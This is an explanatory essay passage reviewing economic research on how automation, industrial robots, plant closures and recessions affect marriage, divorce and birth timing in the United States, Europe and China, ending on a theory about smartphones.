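Imports caused the job losses in Denmark and Germany, but in the United States a machine once eliminated one of the most common jobs for young women, telephone operator. Early operators connected each call by hand. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) uses the differences in timing to study what happened to the women.

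The number of young, white, American-born operators in a city fell by 50–80% after the switch, according to a summary of the study from the Cato Institute, a think tank. Young women who came of age later were as likely to work as earlier cohorts, as secretarial and other clerical jobs grew, along with lower-paid service jobs. These women were no more likely to marry or have children, and they did not stay in school longer.

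The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used linked census records to compare them with working women of the same age, marital status and number of children who lived in the same kind of neighbourhood. Ten years later, the former operators were more likely to have lower-paid jobs or no job at all.

Newspapers at the time assumed that marriage would solve the problem. In *Adjusting to Automation*, a Broadstreet blog post about their research, Feigenbaum and Gross recount a 1925 *Indianapolis Star* story headlined "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger". It reported that 25 of the 250 operators in one office were about to marry, nine of them supposedly on the day after the switch. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence in census records that the women who lost their jobs had turned to marriage or childbearing instead.

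The loss of operators' jobs is the closest historical case to the automation of women's office work, and it doesn't fit the idea that women who lose work turn to family life. But operators held only about 2% of the jobs of young, white, American-born women, so even a strong response among those affected would have been hard to detect in a whole city's marriage rate. Other office work was also growing quickly enough to replace the lost jobs, so having a child cost young women entering the labour market about as much in lost earnings as before. The opportunity-cost argument therefore predicts little change in births.

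## Robots, education and the timing of births in Europe and China

The telephone operators studied in the census had already lost their jobs. Many more people have jobs that may one day be automated, and a woman who doesn't know whether her job will last may put off having a child until she knows.

European researchers have studied both when women have children and how many they have. On average, robots changed births very little. First births came slightly later in regions where many women had a medium level of education, and births fell in some regions with many factories or few graduates. Most Chinese studies report fewer marriages or births, but some have weak designs.

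### Why uncertainty can delay a birth

The economist Priya Ranjan argued in 1999 that having a child is like a company making an investment it can't reverse. While a couple's prospects are unclear, they can gain something by waiting.

Suppose a woman will learn within a year whether she will keep her job, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A child would leave her 30 points better off if she keeps the job and 20 points worse off if she loses it. If she has the child now, she gains 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5 points on average, which is better than having no child. If she waits, she can choose to have the child only if she keeps the job. Being a year older would reduce her gain from the child by 4 points, so waiting gives her an average gain of 0.5 × (30 − 4) = 13 points, and she waits.

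| Her situation | Average gain from a child now | Average gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Job at risk | 5 | 13 |
| Job safe | 30 | 26 |
| Job at risk with more at stake (+50 or −40) | 5 | 23 |
| Job at risk, and waiting costs 25 points because she is 39 | 5 | 2.5 |

When more is at stake, the average gain from having a child now is still 5 points, but waiting becomes more attractive. Uncertainty can therefore delay births even if people's prospects are no worse on average. Waiting becomes less attractive with age, which agrees with the Danish finding that women near the end of their fertile years had children sooner after losing work. In the example, half of the women who wait lose their jobs and then have no child unless their prospects recover, so a delay can become permanent.

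### Waiting for a cheaper moment

Even without uncertainty, expected changes in pay can also affect when a woman has a child. If she earns $30,000 and expects automation to cut her pay by a tenth, a year off work costs her $30,000 now but $27,000 later, so she saves $3,000 by waiting. A woman with the same salary who expects a 10% raise saves $3,000 by having the child now.

The same opportunity-cost argument applies here to future pay. The Danish textile workers had already lost their pay, so delaying a birth would not have reduced the earnings they gave up to have a child.

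Both arguments suggest that robots would delay births mainly among people with mid-level skills. In recent decades machines and software have replaced routine work such as assembly and bookkeeping, which people with a secondary education often do. Demand has grown for professionals and for workers in less skilled jobs that need adaptability or contact with people. Economists call this routine-biased technological change.

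### Age at first birth in seven countries

Claudio Costanzo tested this idea in *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing*, with data on 59 regions of Austria, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden from 2000 to 2021. He measures each region's exposure to robots using its mix of industries in 1995, and instruments for exposure with robot adoption in Denmark, France and Italy.

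On average, robots had no clear effect on the age at which women had their first child. The estimated effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers was a delay of 0.06 years, or about three weeks, with a margin of error several times as large.

European regional statistics don't break down births by the mother's education, so Costanzo identified regions where the share of women with low, medium or high education was above the European average. A region can be above average for more than one education level. The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on the average age at first birth.

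| Regions with an above-average share of women with | Difference from other regions | Effect within these regions |
|---|---|---|
| Low education | 3.0 months earlier | 1.7 months earlier |
| Middling education | 2.7 months later | 0.8 months later |
| High education | 3.0 months earlier | 1.5 months earlier |

Costanzo emphasises the differences in the middle column, which are all highly significant. The last column adds the estimated effect in the other regions to give the total change. On that measure, robots delayed first births in regions with middling education by less than a month. Most of the 2.7-month difference arises because first births came earlier in the other regions.

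Births at each age show the same shift. For each extra robot, regions with many less educated women had about 8 more births per 1,000 women at age 25 and 10 fewer at age 32 than other regions, so the total hardly changed. In regions with medium education levels, births fell slightly in the early twenties but rose by about 8 per 1,000 at age 31, which more than made up for the earlier fall.

The car industry has the largest influence on the estimates, but the differences became larger when Costanzo removed it and remained when Costanzo dropped each country in turn. It is harder to rule out that ages at first birth were already changing, because the regional data begin only in 2000. Costanzo compared countries where robot use grew quickly early on, such as Germany, with countries where it grew later, such as Austria. The shifts in age began a few years later in the second group. This timing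 is consistent with an effect of robots, but in the countries that adopted robots early the shifts had probably started before 2000.

Bogusz (2025), in *Structural labor market changes, family behavior, and well-being in Europe*, also finds that workers with a middling education are at a disadvantage where robots spread. Robots lowered their well-being and raised that of workers with less or more education. The harm was greater for women than for men.

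### A model of when to have a first child

Uncertainty and expected pay both predict the regional pattern, so Costanzo built a model to compare them. It simulates 100,000 women with different levels of education, who each decide three times a year whether to try for a first child or wait.

Her benefit from a child is greatest at the age she prefers, which averages 30 and is higher for women with more education. It declines faster if she has the child too early than if she has it too late. The cost *C* is the time and money a child takes, including lost career progress, and it changes as follows:

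d*C* = *σC* d*W* + Γ(*C*) d*N*

The first term represents the ordinary ups and downs of life, where d*W* is random and *σ* sets their size. The second term applies only when new robots arrive, which happens on average every six and a half years.

In one version of the model, robots change how much the cost fluctuates, to represent uncertainty. In the other, they change its level, to represent a change in expected pay. The direction and size of the change depend on the woman's education, a relationship Costanzo took from a 1997 survey that asked people in several countries whether new technology would create or destroy jobs. Among women aged 18 to 45, those with a medium level of education were the most worried.

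The model finds a woman's best choice by working backwards from the end of her fertile years, comparing the value of having a child now with the expected value of waiting. She can try only once, with a lower chance of success the older she is, and if the attempt fails she remains childless. Without robots, the simulated women have their first child at age 30.4 on average, and 10.2% have none.

Uncertainty had almost no effect. When Costanzo changed the size of the fluctuations by 20% a year, about as much as stock-market volatility rose during the dot-com bubble, the average age at first birth moved by less than 0.01 years, or under four days. Changing the cost by 5% had a much larger effect. It delayed births by about 0.2 years in a population with mostly middling skills, but brought them forward by about 0.1 years in a low-skilled population and 0.3 years in a high-skilled one. Childlessness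 rose by around 0.8% in the mostly middling-skilled population, fell by about as much in the high-skilled one and barely changed in the low-skilled one.

These results favour expected pay over uncertainty, but they depend heavily on the inputs. The ordinary fluctuations in the model are small, between 3.6% and 7.2%, so making them a fifth larger adds little risk. A worker who may lose her whole trade faces something closer to the earlier example, in which one piece of news decides whether she can afford a child, and the model does not include that kind of uncertainty. An earlier draft, *Industrial Robots and Fertility Timing in Europe*, explained the same regional pattern by the value of waiting, so the regional data alone do not show which explanation is right.

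### Birth rates in six countries

Costanzo's study is mainly about timing. The main European evidence on the number of births comes from *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023). They studied 34 regions in Germany, 22 in France, 20 in Italy, 35 in the United Kingdom, 16 in Poland and 8 in Czechia. Most of these regions have between 0.8 and 3 million people. The data run from 1997 to 2017, except in Poland and Czechia, where they start in 2007. They combined these two countries because robots arrived there later.

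They calculated exposure to robots from each region's industries in 1994 (2004 for Poland and Czechia) and related it to birth rates two years later. As instruments, they used robot numbers in seven other European countries (nine for Poland and Czechia). They controlled for the region's age structure, education and the share of women in the labour force.

The table shows their estimates of how one more robot per 1,000 workers changes births per 1,000 women. The column for all ages shows the change in the total fertility rate, and the other columns show roughly how much each age group contributes. Results marked ‡ are statistically significant, and those marked † are marginally significant.

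| Country | All ages | 20–24 | 25–29 | 30–34 | 35–39 | 40–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −1.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.1‡ | −0.5‡ |
| France | +0.3 | −1.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Italy | −11.8† | −2.0 | −9.0‡ | −1.2 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| United Kingdom | +16.8 | −8.7 | +7.9 | +13.3 | +10.9 | +3.9† |
| Czechia and Poland | +5.3 | +1.0 | −4.4 | +5.0 | +2.5† | −0.5 |

Total fertility changed only in Italy, where it fell by about 0.012 children per woman, or just under 1%, and that result is only marginally significant. Across the European Union, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers tripled between the mid-1990s and 2019, to 114. In a region where a fifth of workers are in manufacturing, that increase amounts to about 1.5 more robots per 1,000 workers, which by the Italian estimate would mean 0.02 fewer children per woman.

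Only six of the 35 estimates are at least marginally significant, counting the rates for women over 45, which the table leaves out. Chance alone would produce three or four.

### Which European regions lost births

Matysiak and colleagues expected the averages to hide opposite effects, because robots destroy factory jobs but also make firms more productive. They therefore let the effect vary by type of region.

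In Germany and the United Kingdom, robots lowered total fertility more in regions with a larger share of workers in manufacturing. For Germany the estimated effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers, in births per 1,000 women, is

−22 + 0.3 × (percentage of workers outside manufacturing)

The study treats the −22 as the effect in highly industrialised regions, but strictly it describes a region where everyone works in manufacturing. Where 30% do, the formula gives a result close to zero. For the United Kingdom, the formula is −223 + 3.1 × the percentage of workers outside manufacturing, which gives a fall of about 6 births where 30% of workers are in manufacturing and a rise of about 25 where 20% are. The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In France, the additional losses appeared only among women over 40. The Italian results showed no clear pattern, and in Czechia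 and Poland robots tended to raise births in the more industrial regions.

The effect of robots on births depended most clearly on education in Germany. There, one more robot per 1,000 workers is estimated to change the number of births per 1,000 women by −16 + 0.5 × the percentage of people with higher education. That is about 6 fewer births where 20% of people are highly educated and about 4 more where 40% are. Italy tended to show the same pattern, as did Czechia and Poland at some ages. In France the pattern was reversed, with robots raising births in less educated regions. In the United Kingdom, the effect on the total fertility rate did not depend on education.

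The study also concludes that robots did more harm in regions with fewer jobs in technology and knowledge-intensive industries. This is its weakest result, because the share of these jobs made no significant difference to total fertility in any country. In Germany, however, regions with more of these jobs had fewer births at ages 25–29 as robots spread and somewhat more at 35–39, which looks like postponement.

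Matysiak and colleagues expected births to fall most where factories employed mainly men, as in the American trade study. They found this pattern in the United Kingdom, and a similar but mostly insignificant one in Czechia and Poland. In Germany, France and Italy, births fell more where women held a larger share of factory jobs. The researchers suggest that women in these three countries left factory work faster than men and ended up in insecure service jobs. Bogusz takes this as evidence that automation isn't mainly a threat to men.

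The countries also differ without an obvious pattern. Germany had some of the clearest losses even though its workers have strong job protection. Matysiak and colleagues think robots replaced fewer people in Poland and Czechia because wages there are low, and that the French respond less to insecurity because having two children is a strong norm and the state supports families generously. Six countries are too few to test these explanations.

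Matysiak and colleagues ran 175 regressions, so some of the significant results are probably due to chance. Eurostat withholds some regional job figures to protect confidentiality, and filling those gaps probably biased the estimates towards zero. The data also don't account for people who commute to work in another region. They conclude that robots were not the main reason birth rates fell in rich countries after the Great Recession.

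### Swedish workers followed one by one

Regional averages can't show which people changed their plans. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) uses population registers to follow Swedes aged 18 to 45 from 1994 to 2017. Sweden is one of the world's heaviest users of robots, and its total fertility rate fell from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024.

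The study measured how many robots had entered each person's industry since 1993, beyond what the industry's growth would explain, and used the number of robots in the same industries in Finland as an instrumental variable. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in robots changed the chance of each event. The first three rows cover people who were working, and the last covers people who had left an industry with robots and had no job.

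| Group | Women: first birth | Women: divorce | Men: first birth | Men: first marriage | Men: divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper secondary school or less | +1% | +8% | −9% | −2% | +8% |
| Shorter courses after school | −5% | +5% | −2% | +1% | −6% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +5% | −17% | +6% | +4% | −18% |
| Left an industry with robots, not working | −12% | −5% | −17% | −13% | +7% |

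The clearest result is that graduates divorced much less when their industries added robots. Divorce rose among less educated women and the least educated men. Differences in first births among people still at work are less than two standard errors from zero. Matysiak and colleagues argue that significance tests are unnecessary because they have data on the whole population. But only about 15 groups of industries used robots, so anything else that happened in a few of them could explain differences this small.

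People who lost contact with work had the largest fall in births and, among men, in marriages. Their results are the hardest to interpret because the group includes only people who didn't find new work, some of whom may have been ill or had other problems. Someone who left a car factory and found a job in a shop, for example, counts as a shop worker. The instrument accounts for why an industry bought robots, but not for who ended up jobless.

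The Swedish results match the American robot study's finding of marital instability among less educated workers, but show the opposite among graduates. The registers do not identify unmarried couples before 2011, so some of the fall in marriage could be couples living together instead of marrying. Matysiak and colleagues judge that robots contributed negligibly to the fall in Swedish births, because the effects were small and mostly limited to manufacturing workers.

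### Jobs that demand constant learning

Automation also changes the jobs that remain. If they require people to keep learning, study takes up evenings and weekends, and a career break sets workers back further because their skills go out of date faster. But these jobs often pay well and last, which makes a family easier to afford.

To find out which effect is stronger, Luo, Jarosz and Matysiak (*Childbearing in the Knowledge-Based Society*, 2025) studied 3,488 women and 3,267 men in Germany born between 1965 and 1984. They used an American database of occupations to rate how much each job requires people to keep their knowledge up to date, and divided the jobs into four groups. They then compared when people had their first child, allowing for differences such as education and income.

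By their late twenties, 46% of women who had started in the least demanding jobs were mothers, compared with 33% of those who had started in the most demanding ones. By their early forties the gap had nearly closed, with 23.7% of the first group and 26.5% of the second childless. Women in jobs that demand constant learning had therefore mostly delayed motherhood rather than forgone it.

Men in the most demanding jobs also became fathers later, but more of them eventually had children. At 45, about 31% of men who had started in the more demanding half of jobs were childless, compared with about 36% of men who had started in the less demanding half. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference between the sexes partly to German mothers doing more of the childcare and often cutting their working hours.

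The study counts only first births, so it can't show whether women who started late had fewer children overall. It also compares people who chose different jobs, and women who already wanted children later may have been more willing to take demanding work. The researchers had no reliable information about partners, and they estimated income with a statistical model for about three-quarters of the births.

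Bogusz looked at a broader group of jobs in Germany, those made up of complex tasks that don't follow a routine. People in these jobs were the least likely to remain childless. Women in them were the most likely to return to work after their first child, and were also more likely to have a second. Mothers in routine jobs had a higher risk of unemployment. The result on learning was slightly different for women, as those in the most demanding jobs were a little more often childless. The two measures overlap, but a job may involve difficult tasks without requiring new skills every few years.

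### Robots and family life in China

Since 2013, China has bought more industrial robots each year than any other country, and many of its factory workers have little schooling. Robots might therefore do more harm there than in Europe. The best-designed study finds large effects on work but small ones on families.

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots*, used a Chinese national survey that interviewed the same people every two years from 2010 to 2016. They measured each city's exposure to robots using its industries in 2000, with robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the chance of having a job by about 6 percentage points and cut hourly pay by about 9%. People who kept their jobs worked 14% more hours, so their annual pay did not clearly change. The losses were larger for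 men and people with less education.

Marriage did not respond, but the number of children fell by about 1%. Families also spent 10% more time on their children's education and 24% more on after-school activities. One explanation is that parents who see machines replacing unskilled workers have fewer children and invest more in each. The effect could be different now, because the one-child policy prevented many couples in China from having a second child until the end of 2015. The estimate for children comes from a working paper. The published version, *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024), describes its subject as labour-market adjustment and reports similar figures for jobs and pay.

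Other Chinese studies report larger changes in marriage. Yu, Zhang and Yan (2024) found that marriage and childbirth declined more in regions with more robots, while divorce did not change. Women's pay, hours and participation in work rose relative to men's in those regions, and the researchers suggest that women's higher status explains the declines.

The instrument is where modern technology first arrived during the Self-Strengthening Movement, a campaign by nineteenth-century officials to import Western machinery and weapons. The movement predates robots by more than a century, but places that industrialised first may also have become richer, more urban and better educated. Each of these changes can reduce marriage on its own, so the results are hard to attribute to robots.

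A 2026 conference paper, *Crisis or New Norm*, links the number of robots in each province to 53,230 survey responses from 2006 to 2018. In provinces with more robots, people married later and less often, cohabited and divorced more often, and intended to have fewer children. They also held less traditional views about sex, marriage and duty to parents.

This is the weakest of the three designs. Its abstract mentions no instrument, and mainland China has only 31 provinces and equivalent regions to compare. Robots also spread fastest in China's richer east, where attitudes and housing costs may have been changing faster for other reasons. The survey measures how many children people intend to have, which often differs from how many they end up having.

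My First Paycheck's *China's Automation Boom Linked to Plummeting Birth Rates* reports a study that found much larger falls in births, with 9.4% fewer children on average and 27.7% fewer among manufacturing workers. The article attributes these falls to "greater exposure" to robots, which is too vague to allow a comparison with the 1% fall in the household survey.

### Low birth rates also bring robots

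South Korea, Japan and Germany have many robots and few births, partly because low birth rates encourage automation. Where birth rates fell decades ago, factories now have fewer workers of the usual age to hire, so they have more reason to buy machines. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that robots reduce births.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested this across countries from 1993 to 2014. They measured ageing as the ratio of workers aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55, who do most manual factory work. When that ratio rose by 10 percentage points, a country added 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

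Technology can also change a country's age structure, for example if young people emigrate when factories automate. To avoid this problem, the researchers used past birth rates as an instrument, since births decades ago can't depend on today's robots. The result was very similar. They also found that American commuting zones that aged faster had more firms that install robots. Ageing had no such effect on computers or ordinary machine tools, as one would expect if factories were using robots to replace missing manual workers.

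A simple comparison between countries would therefore make robots look responsible for birth rates that were already low before robots arrived. The regional studies are less prone to this error because they compare changes within the same region and control for the age of its population. Babies born this year also can't affect the supply of factory workers for about two decades.

The estimates could still be biased. European countries have aged together, so robot adoption in Italy is not completely independent of conditions in Germany. If the industries that depend most on manual workers are concentrated in regions where births were already falling faster, the estimates would overstate the effect of robots.

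In ageing populations, robots may fill jobs for which factories can't find workers. These robots don't take work from young couples, and they may keep factories open. This could be one reason why robots have had such small effects on births in Europe, but none of these studies separates robots that fill vacancies from robots that replace workers.

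## Whether job loss and recessions delay births or prevent them

Most studies of imports, booms and robots compare places, so they can't show whether the people who lost work had children later or not at all. Studies that follow individual workers for years after an employer closed mostly find that women who lose their jobs have slightly fewer children and do not catch up, while a man's job loss matters less if he already has a partner. High unemployment in women's early twenties also leaves more of them childless at 40. None of these effects is large enough to explain why American births kept falling after employment recovered from the Great Recession.

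### Following workers after a closure

Comparing people who lost their jobs with people who kept them can mislead, because a woman who plans to have a baby soon may put less effort into finding work. When a plant closes, everyone there loses their job, whatever their plans. Researchers therefore compare workers from closed plants with similar workers whose plants stayed open. Some also study mass layoffs, but in a layoff the employer may choose whom to dismiss.

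*Are children really inferior goods?* (Lindo, 2010) covers American couples in which the husband lost his job. *Clash of Career and Family* (Del Bono, Weber and Winter-Ebmer, 2008) covers Austrian women, and *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions* (Huttunen and Kellokumpu, 2012) covers Finnish couples. *Job Displacement and First Birth Over the Business Cycle* (Hofmann, Kreyenfeld and Uhlendorff, 2017) covers German women who had no children yet.

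| Country | Who lost the job | Years followed | Effect on births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Women aged 18–35 | 6 | 5–10% fewer, with no catching up |
| Finland | Women aged 20–40 with a partner | 11 | 3 fewer children per 100 women, not made up |
| Finland | Men with a partner aged 20–40 | 11 | No change |
| Germany | Childless women aged 25–40 | 5 | About an eighth fewer first births after job loss in a downturn, no clear change in an upturn |
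| United States | Husbands | 8 | Births came earlier, but slightly fewer in total |

### Why women with careers wait

Del Bono and colleagues used Austria's social security records to find firms that closed between 1990 and 1998. For 14 years before the closures, the women who lost their jobs had children at the same rate as the comparison group. Their birth rates began to diverge about nine months after the closures, when the first babies conceived after the job losses would have been born.

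The gap then grew, from 1–2 births per 100 women after three years to 2–4 after six. That is large compared with the effect of a major family policy. When Austria extended parental leave in 1990 from a child's first birthday to its second, second births rose by 4.9% within three years. Del Bono and colleagues could not follow the women to the end of their fertile years, so some may have had the missing births later.

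They explain the fall by the effect of a birth on a woman's career. Pay usually rises quickly in the first years of a job and then levels off, and mothers' pay rises more slowly. Suppose annual pay goes up by €2,000 a year for five years and then stays flat, but by only €1,000 a year after a birth until it reaches the same level. A woman who has been in her job for five years loses no raises by having a child. If her firm closes and she has to start again, having a child at once makes her annual pay €1,000 lower after one year and €5,000 lower after five than if she had waited, and it catches up only after ten. In total she loses €25,000, which she can avoid by waiting until her pay has levelled off. She may also expect employers to be reluctant to hire the mother of a baby.

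The opportunity-cost argument predicts that job loss raises births, because a woman without a job gives up less pay by having a child. In Austria, the career effect was stronger. Births fell among white-collar and better-paid women, who had the most to rebuild in their careers, but not among blue-collar workers or the lowest-paid third. Time spent unemployed did not lower births beyond the effect of losing the job, though the estimates that separate the two are imprecise.

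The Finnish plant closures happened in 1991–93, during a recession in which unemployment rose from 3% to 17% in under four years. Two years later, women who lost their jobs earned 22% less than similar women, and after eleven years they still earned €1,300 a year less. Huttunen and Kellokumpu estimate three fewer children per 100 women in the version published in 2016. Their estimate in the working paper, which is the source of the other Finnish figures used here, is four fewer, and about five fewer for highly educated women. The average woman in the working paper was 32 when her plant closed and 43 at the end of the study, so most of the missing births will never happen.

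### The contradiction with Denmark

These results are hard to reconcile with those for Danish women, whose births rose when Chinese imports competed with their industries. The Danish increase was largest among graduates and women in top positions, the same groups that had fewer children in Austria and Finland. In Finland births fell only among women over 27, while in Denmark they rose among women from about age 29.

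Both groups of researchers explain their results by the demands of a new career, but Keller and Utar argue that a professional woman responds by having a child first, while Del Bono and colleagues argue that she delays having one. Her choice may depend on whether she can return to her old career. When one Austrian firm closes, others in the same trade may still be hiring, so she can rebuild her position. Chinese competition hit a whole Danish industry, and a woman who had to change trades anyway may have seen less reason to wait. If so, the Danish results are more relevant to workers whose skills become obsolete, but no one has tested this explanation.

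Hofmann and colleagues compared women in Germany who lost jobs between 1978 and 2003 when unemployment was above its trend with those who lost them when it was not. After a job loss in a downturn, the share of women who had a first pregnancy within five years was 3.2 percentage points lower than the 25.7% among women who kept their jobs. After a job loss in better times, the share did not clearly change. The women in the two groups were similar, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for their jobs and earnings. Comparable jobs are also scarce for a woman whose trade has disappeared, so this evidence suggests she would be less likely to have a child.

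### Men who lose their jobs

A man's job loss usually reduces family income more than a woman's does, but it gives the mother no reason to protect her own career. In Finland, a man's job loss cut family income by about 7% after two years, compared with 4% for a woman's, yet it did not change the number of children. Huttunen and Kellokumpu conclude that lost income is not what reduces births. But Finnish unemployment insurance replaced about 60% of pay for up to 500 days, so families lost much less income than they would have with weaker support.

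In the United States, Lindo found that couples had children sooner after the husband lost his job but ended up with slightly fewer. Couples who had been waiting for his pay to rise may have had children sooner if they no longer expected a raise. Huttunen and Kellokumpu's summary of the study says that births were higher in the first years and lower in years three to eight. The total reduction was not statistically significant when Lindo allowed for fixed differences between individuals. Hofmann and colleagues report that the published Austrian study also found that men's job loss reduced births, equally for high and low earners.

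Halla, Schmieder and Weber, in *Job Displacement, Family Dynamics and Spousal Labor Supply*, found that Austrian wives worked somewhat more after their husbands lost their jobs, but the wives' extra earnings replaced only a tiny part of the lost income. In the short term, public transfers and lower taxes made up for more of it.

These effects are much weaker than the fall in births that Autor and colleagues found when imports hit men's industries in American towns. One reason may be that Lindo and the Finnish researchers studied men who already had a wife or partner, whereas much of the fall in the American towns came from people who never married. Many people in those towns who kept their jobs also lost customers or wages.

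### Job loss and divorce

Huttunen and Kellokumpu also recorded whether people were still with the same partner, married or not. Men who lost their jobs in a plant closure were 1.1 percentage points more likely to have separated a year later (marginally significant). After mass layoffs, the increase was 2.0 points. Women's job loss had no clear effect on separations after closures, but after mass layoffs it raised them by 1.8 points in the first year and 2.3 points by the eleventh. Their conclusion that a woman's job loss doesn't lead to divorce therefore holds only for closures.

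The closures are the better test because other layoffs can be selective. In some male-dominated Finnish industries, employers had to dismiss workers without children and with the shortest service first, and couples that include such workers may separate more often anyway. Hofmann and colleagues cite research by Charles and Stephens and by Eliason that also found a higher risk of divorce after job loss. In Finland at least, the increase was small, and after closures it was limited to men.

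### Unemployment in the early twenties

Job-loss studies leave out young people who never get a good first job. *Short and Long-Term Effects of Unemployment on Fertility* (Currie and Schwandt, 2015) included them by using about 140 million American birth records from 1975 to 2010. The records list the mother's year and state of birth, so the study could follow, for example, all women born in Ohio in 1965, wherever they later lived. It then compared groups that had faced higher or lower unemployment at each age.

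Women born between 1961 and 1970 had on average 1,916 conceptions per 1,000 by age 40, counting only those that led to a live birth. Each additional percentage point of unemployment when they were 20 to 24 lowered that number by 14.2. The loss was only about 6 in the short term but more than doubled as the women got older, with most of the increase between ages 25 and 30.

Unemployment during women's teenage years reduced conceptions by 9.6 per 1,000 by age 25, but the women had largely made up the difference by 40. The same economic shock a few years later prevented births rather than delaying them.

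Most of the lasting loss came from women who never had children. A one-point rise in the unemployment rate when women were 20 to 24 raised the share who were childless at 30 by 0.68 points and at 40 by 0.51 points, from an average of 18.4%. That is about five more childless women per 1,000. They would otherwise have had an average of 2.35 conceptions each, which accounts for about 12 of the 14.2 conceptions lost per 1,000 women.

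The share of women who had never married by 40 also rose by about half a percentage point. Currie and Schwandt suggest that young men who start work in a recession earn less for years, which makes them less attractive partners. This explanation fits the evidence from towns that lost men's jobs, but they did not test it separately. The women's education did not change. The results cover only women born within a single decade, who were in their early twenties between 1981 and 1994.

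### Temporary contracts and repeated unemployment

Many people whose work is disappearing move between temporary jobs and unemployment instead of losing their work in a single closure. *Employment Instability and Fertility in Europe* (Alderotti, Vignoli and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of many European studies. For men, unemployment reduced births more than a temporary contract did. Women were least likely to have a child when they had a temporary contract. Temporary work had the worst effect in Southern Europe, where families and unemployed people get the least support. Studies that ignored people's income and partners overstated the harm, so some of the apparent effect of insecurity reflects those two factors.

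*Employment Instability and Childbirth over the Last 20 Years in Italy* analyses Italian labour force surveys for 2000–2020 and finds that both men and women were less likely to have a child after a year of unemployment or temporary work. Women outside the labour force were more likely to have a baby, and about 93% of them gave housework and family as their reason for being outside it. Some of these women had probably left work because they wanted a child, a problem that studies of plant closures avoid. Greulich and Rendall (2026), in *An Ongoing Gender Revolution in Europe*, call women's stable employment a precondition for couples' first births.

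Both findings count against the idea that women who lose secure work will respond by having children. An insecure job lowers a woman's pay without freeing much of her time, and it may not give her the right to return after leave.

### Births after the Great Recession

American births fell during the Great Recession, and economists expected them to recover with the economy, as they had after earlier downturns. Births kept falling, and the general fertility rate is now 22% below its 2007 level, according to Michigan Public's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026).

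A continued fall in births doesn't by itself rule out the recession as a cause, because the effect of unemployment in a woman's early twenties grows for years afterwards. Currie and Schwandt estimated this effect for the 9.2 million American-born women who were in their early twenties during the recession. The recession raised the average unemployment rate they faced over five years by 3.22 points, which implies about 427,000 fewer births by age 40 and 151,000 more childless women. These women are reaching 40 now, so researchers will soon be able to check the estimate.

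That loss is 2.4% of the children the women would otherwise have had, or about 0.05 children each. The total fertility rate has fallen by nearly 0.5 since 2008, so the recession accounts for perhaps a tenth of the decline. This is a rough estimate because it compares a lifetime total with a single year's rate. The recession also can't explain falling births among women now in their early twenties, who were small children in 2008.

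European estimates are similarly small. *The Great Recession and Fertility in Europe* links a 10-point rise in unemployment to a fall of slightly more than 0.04 in the total fertility rate across EU regions from 2001 to 2014, with the clearest effects below age 30. At that rate, unemployment would have had to rise by more than 40 points to produce the fall in European births between 2019 and 2024. A rise in long-term unemployment, which is closer to obsolescence, also went with fewer births at every age except 15–19.

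### Shifting priorities

Kearney and Levine argue that economic conditions in particular years explain little of the decline in birth rates in rich countries. They think each generation has given parenthood a lower priority than the last, because norms about work, raising children and gender roles have changed and adults have more ways to spend their time and money. They do not think changing tastes or the expense of children alone explains the decline, so they expect small cash payments to parents to have little effect.

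On this account, lost work plays a small role in the decline as a temporary setback, but it may also shape a generation, because young people who grow up where good jobs for men are disappearing may come to see marriage and children as less central. Kearney and Riley Wilson similarly proposed that men's falling earnings started the retreat from marriage and that norms then kept it going. Although the decline runs from one generation to the next, this does not prove that norms caused it, since Currie and Schwandt found a lasting difference between generations that came from the job market.

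Evidence on whether women's desire for children has fallen is mixed. Bradley, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *What's Behind Declining Birth Rates in the US?*, compared generations of American women at the same ages. The desire to have children had fallen sharply only in Generation Z, the youngest. Every generation since the baby boomers had more medical difficulty having children. If these findings are right, a weaker desire for children does not explain why women now in their thirties and forties had fewer than earlier generations, though these women may have made having children a lower priority.

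### Women's independence and men's habits

In *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), the economist Claudia Goldin, who won a Nobel prize for research on women's work, puts more weight on relations between men and women. In her account, women benefited from abandoning traditional roles as they gained education, jobs and control over childbearing, while men benefited from keeping those roles. A woman can have children and keep her career only if her partner does his share at home, and men can't easily prove in advance that they will. Some women therefore have no children, and others wait until it is too late. Goldin thinks the mismatch is worst in countries that grew rich suddenly, because men's habits at home changed more slowly than women's opportunities.

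Goldin mentions young men's shrinking job opportunities as another cause, but considers them less widespread across countries and decades than women's independence. A man without steady work may still find it harder to convince a woman that he'll be a dependable father, so job loss could make the mismatch worse. However, Goldin stresses men's contribution at home more than their pay.

The argument also mainly concerns the decline from the 1970s to the early 2000s. It does not easily explain why American births began to fall in 2007, since women had been gaining independence for decades by then.

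### The iPhone

Caitlin Myers and Ezekiel Hooper looked for something that did change in 2007 and chose the smartphone. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026) describes their theory that phones take up time people would otherwise spend forming relationships.

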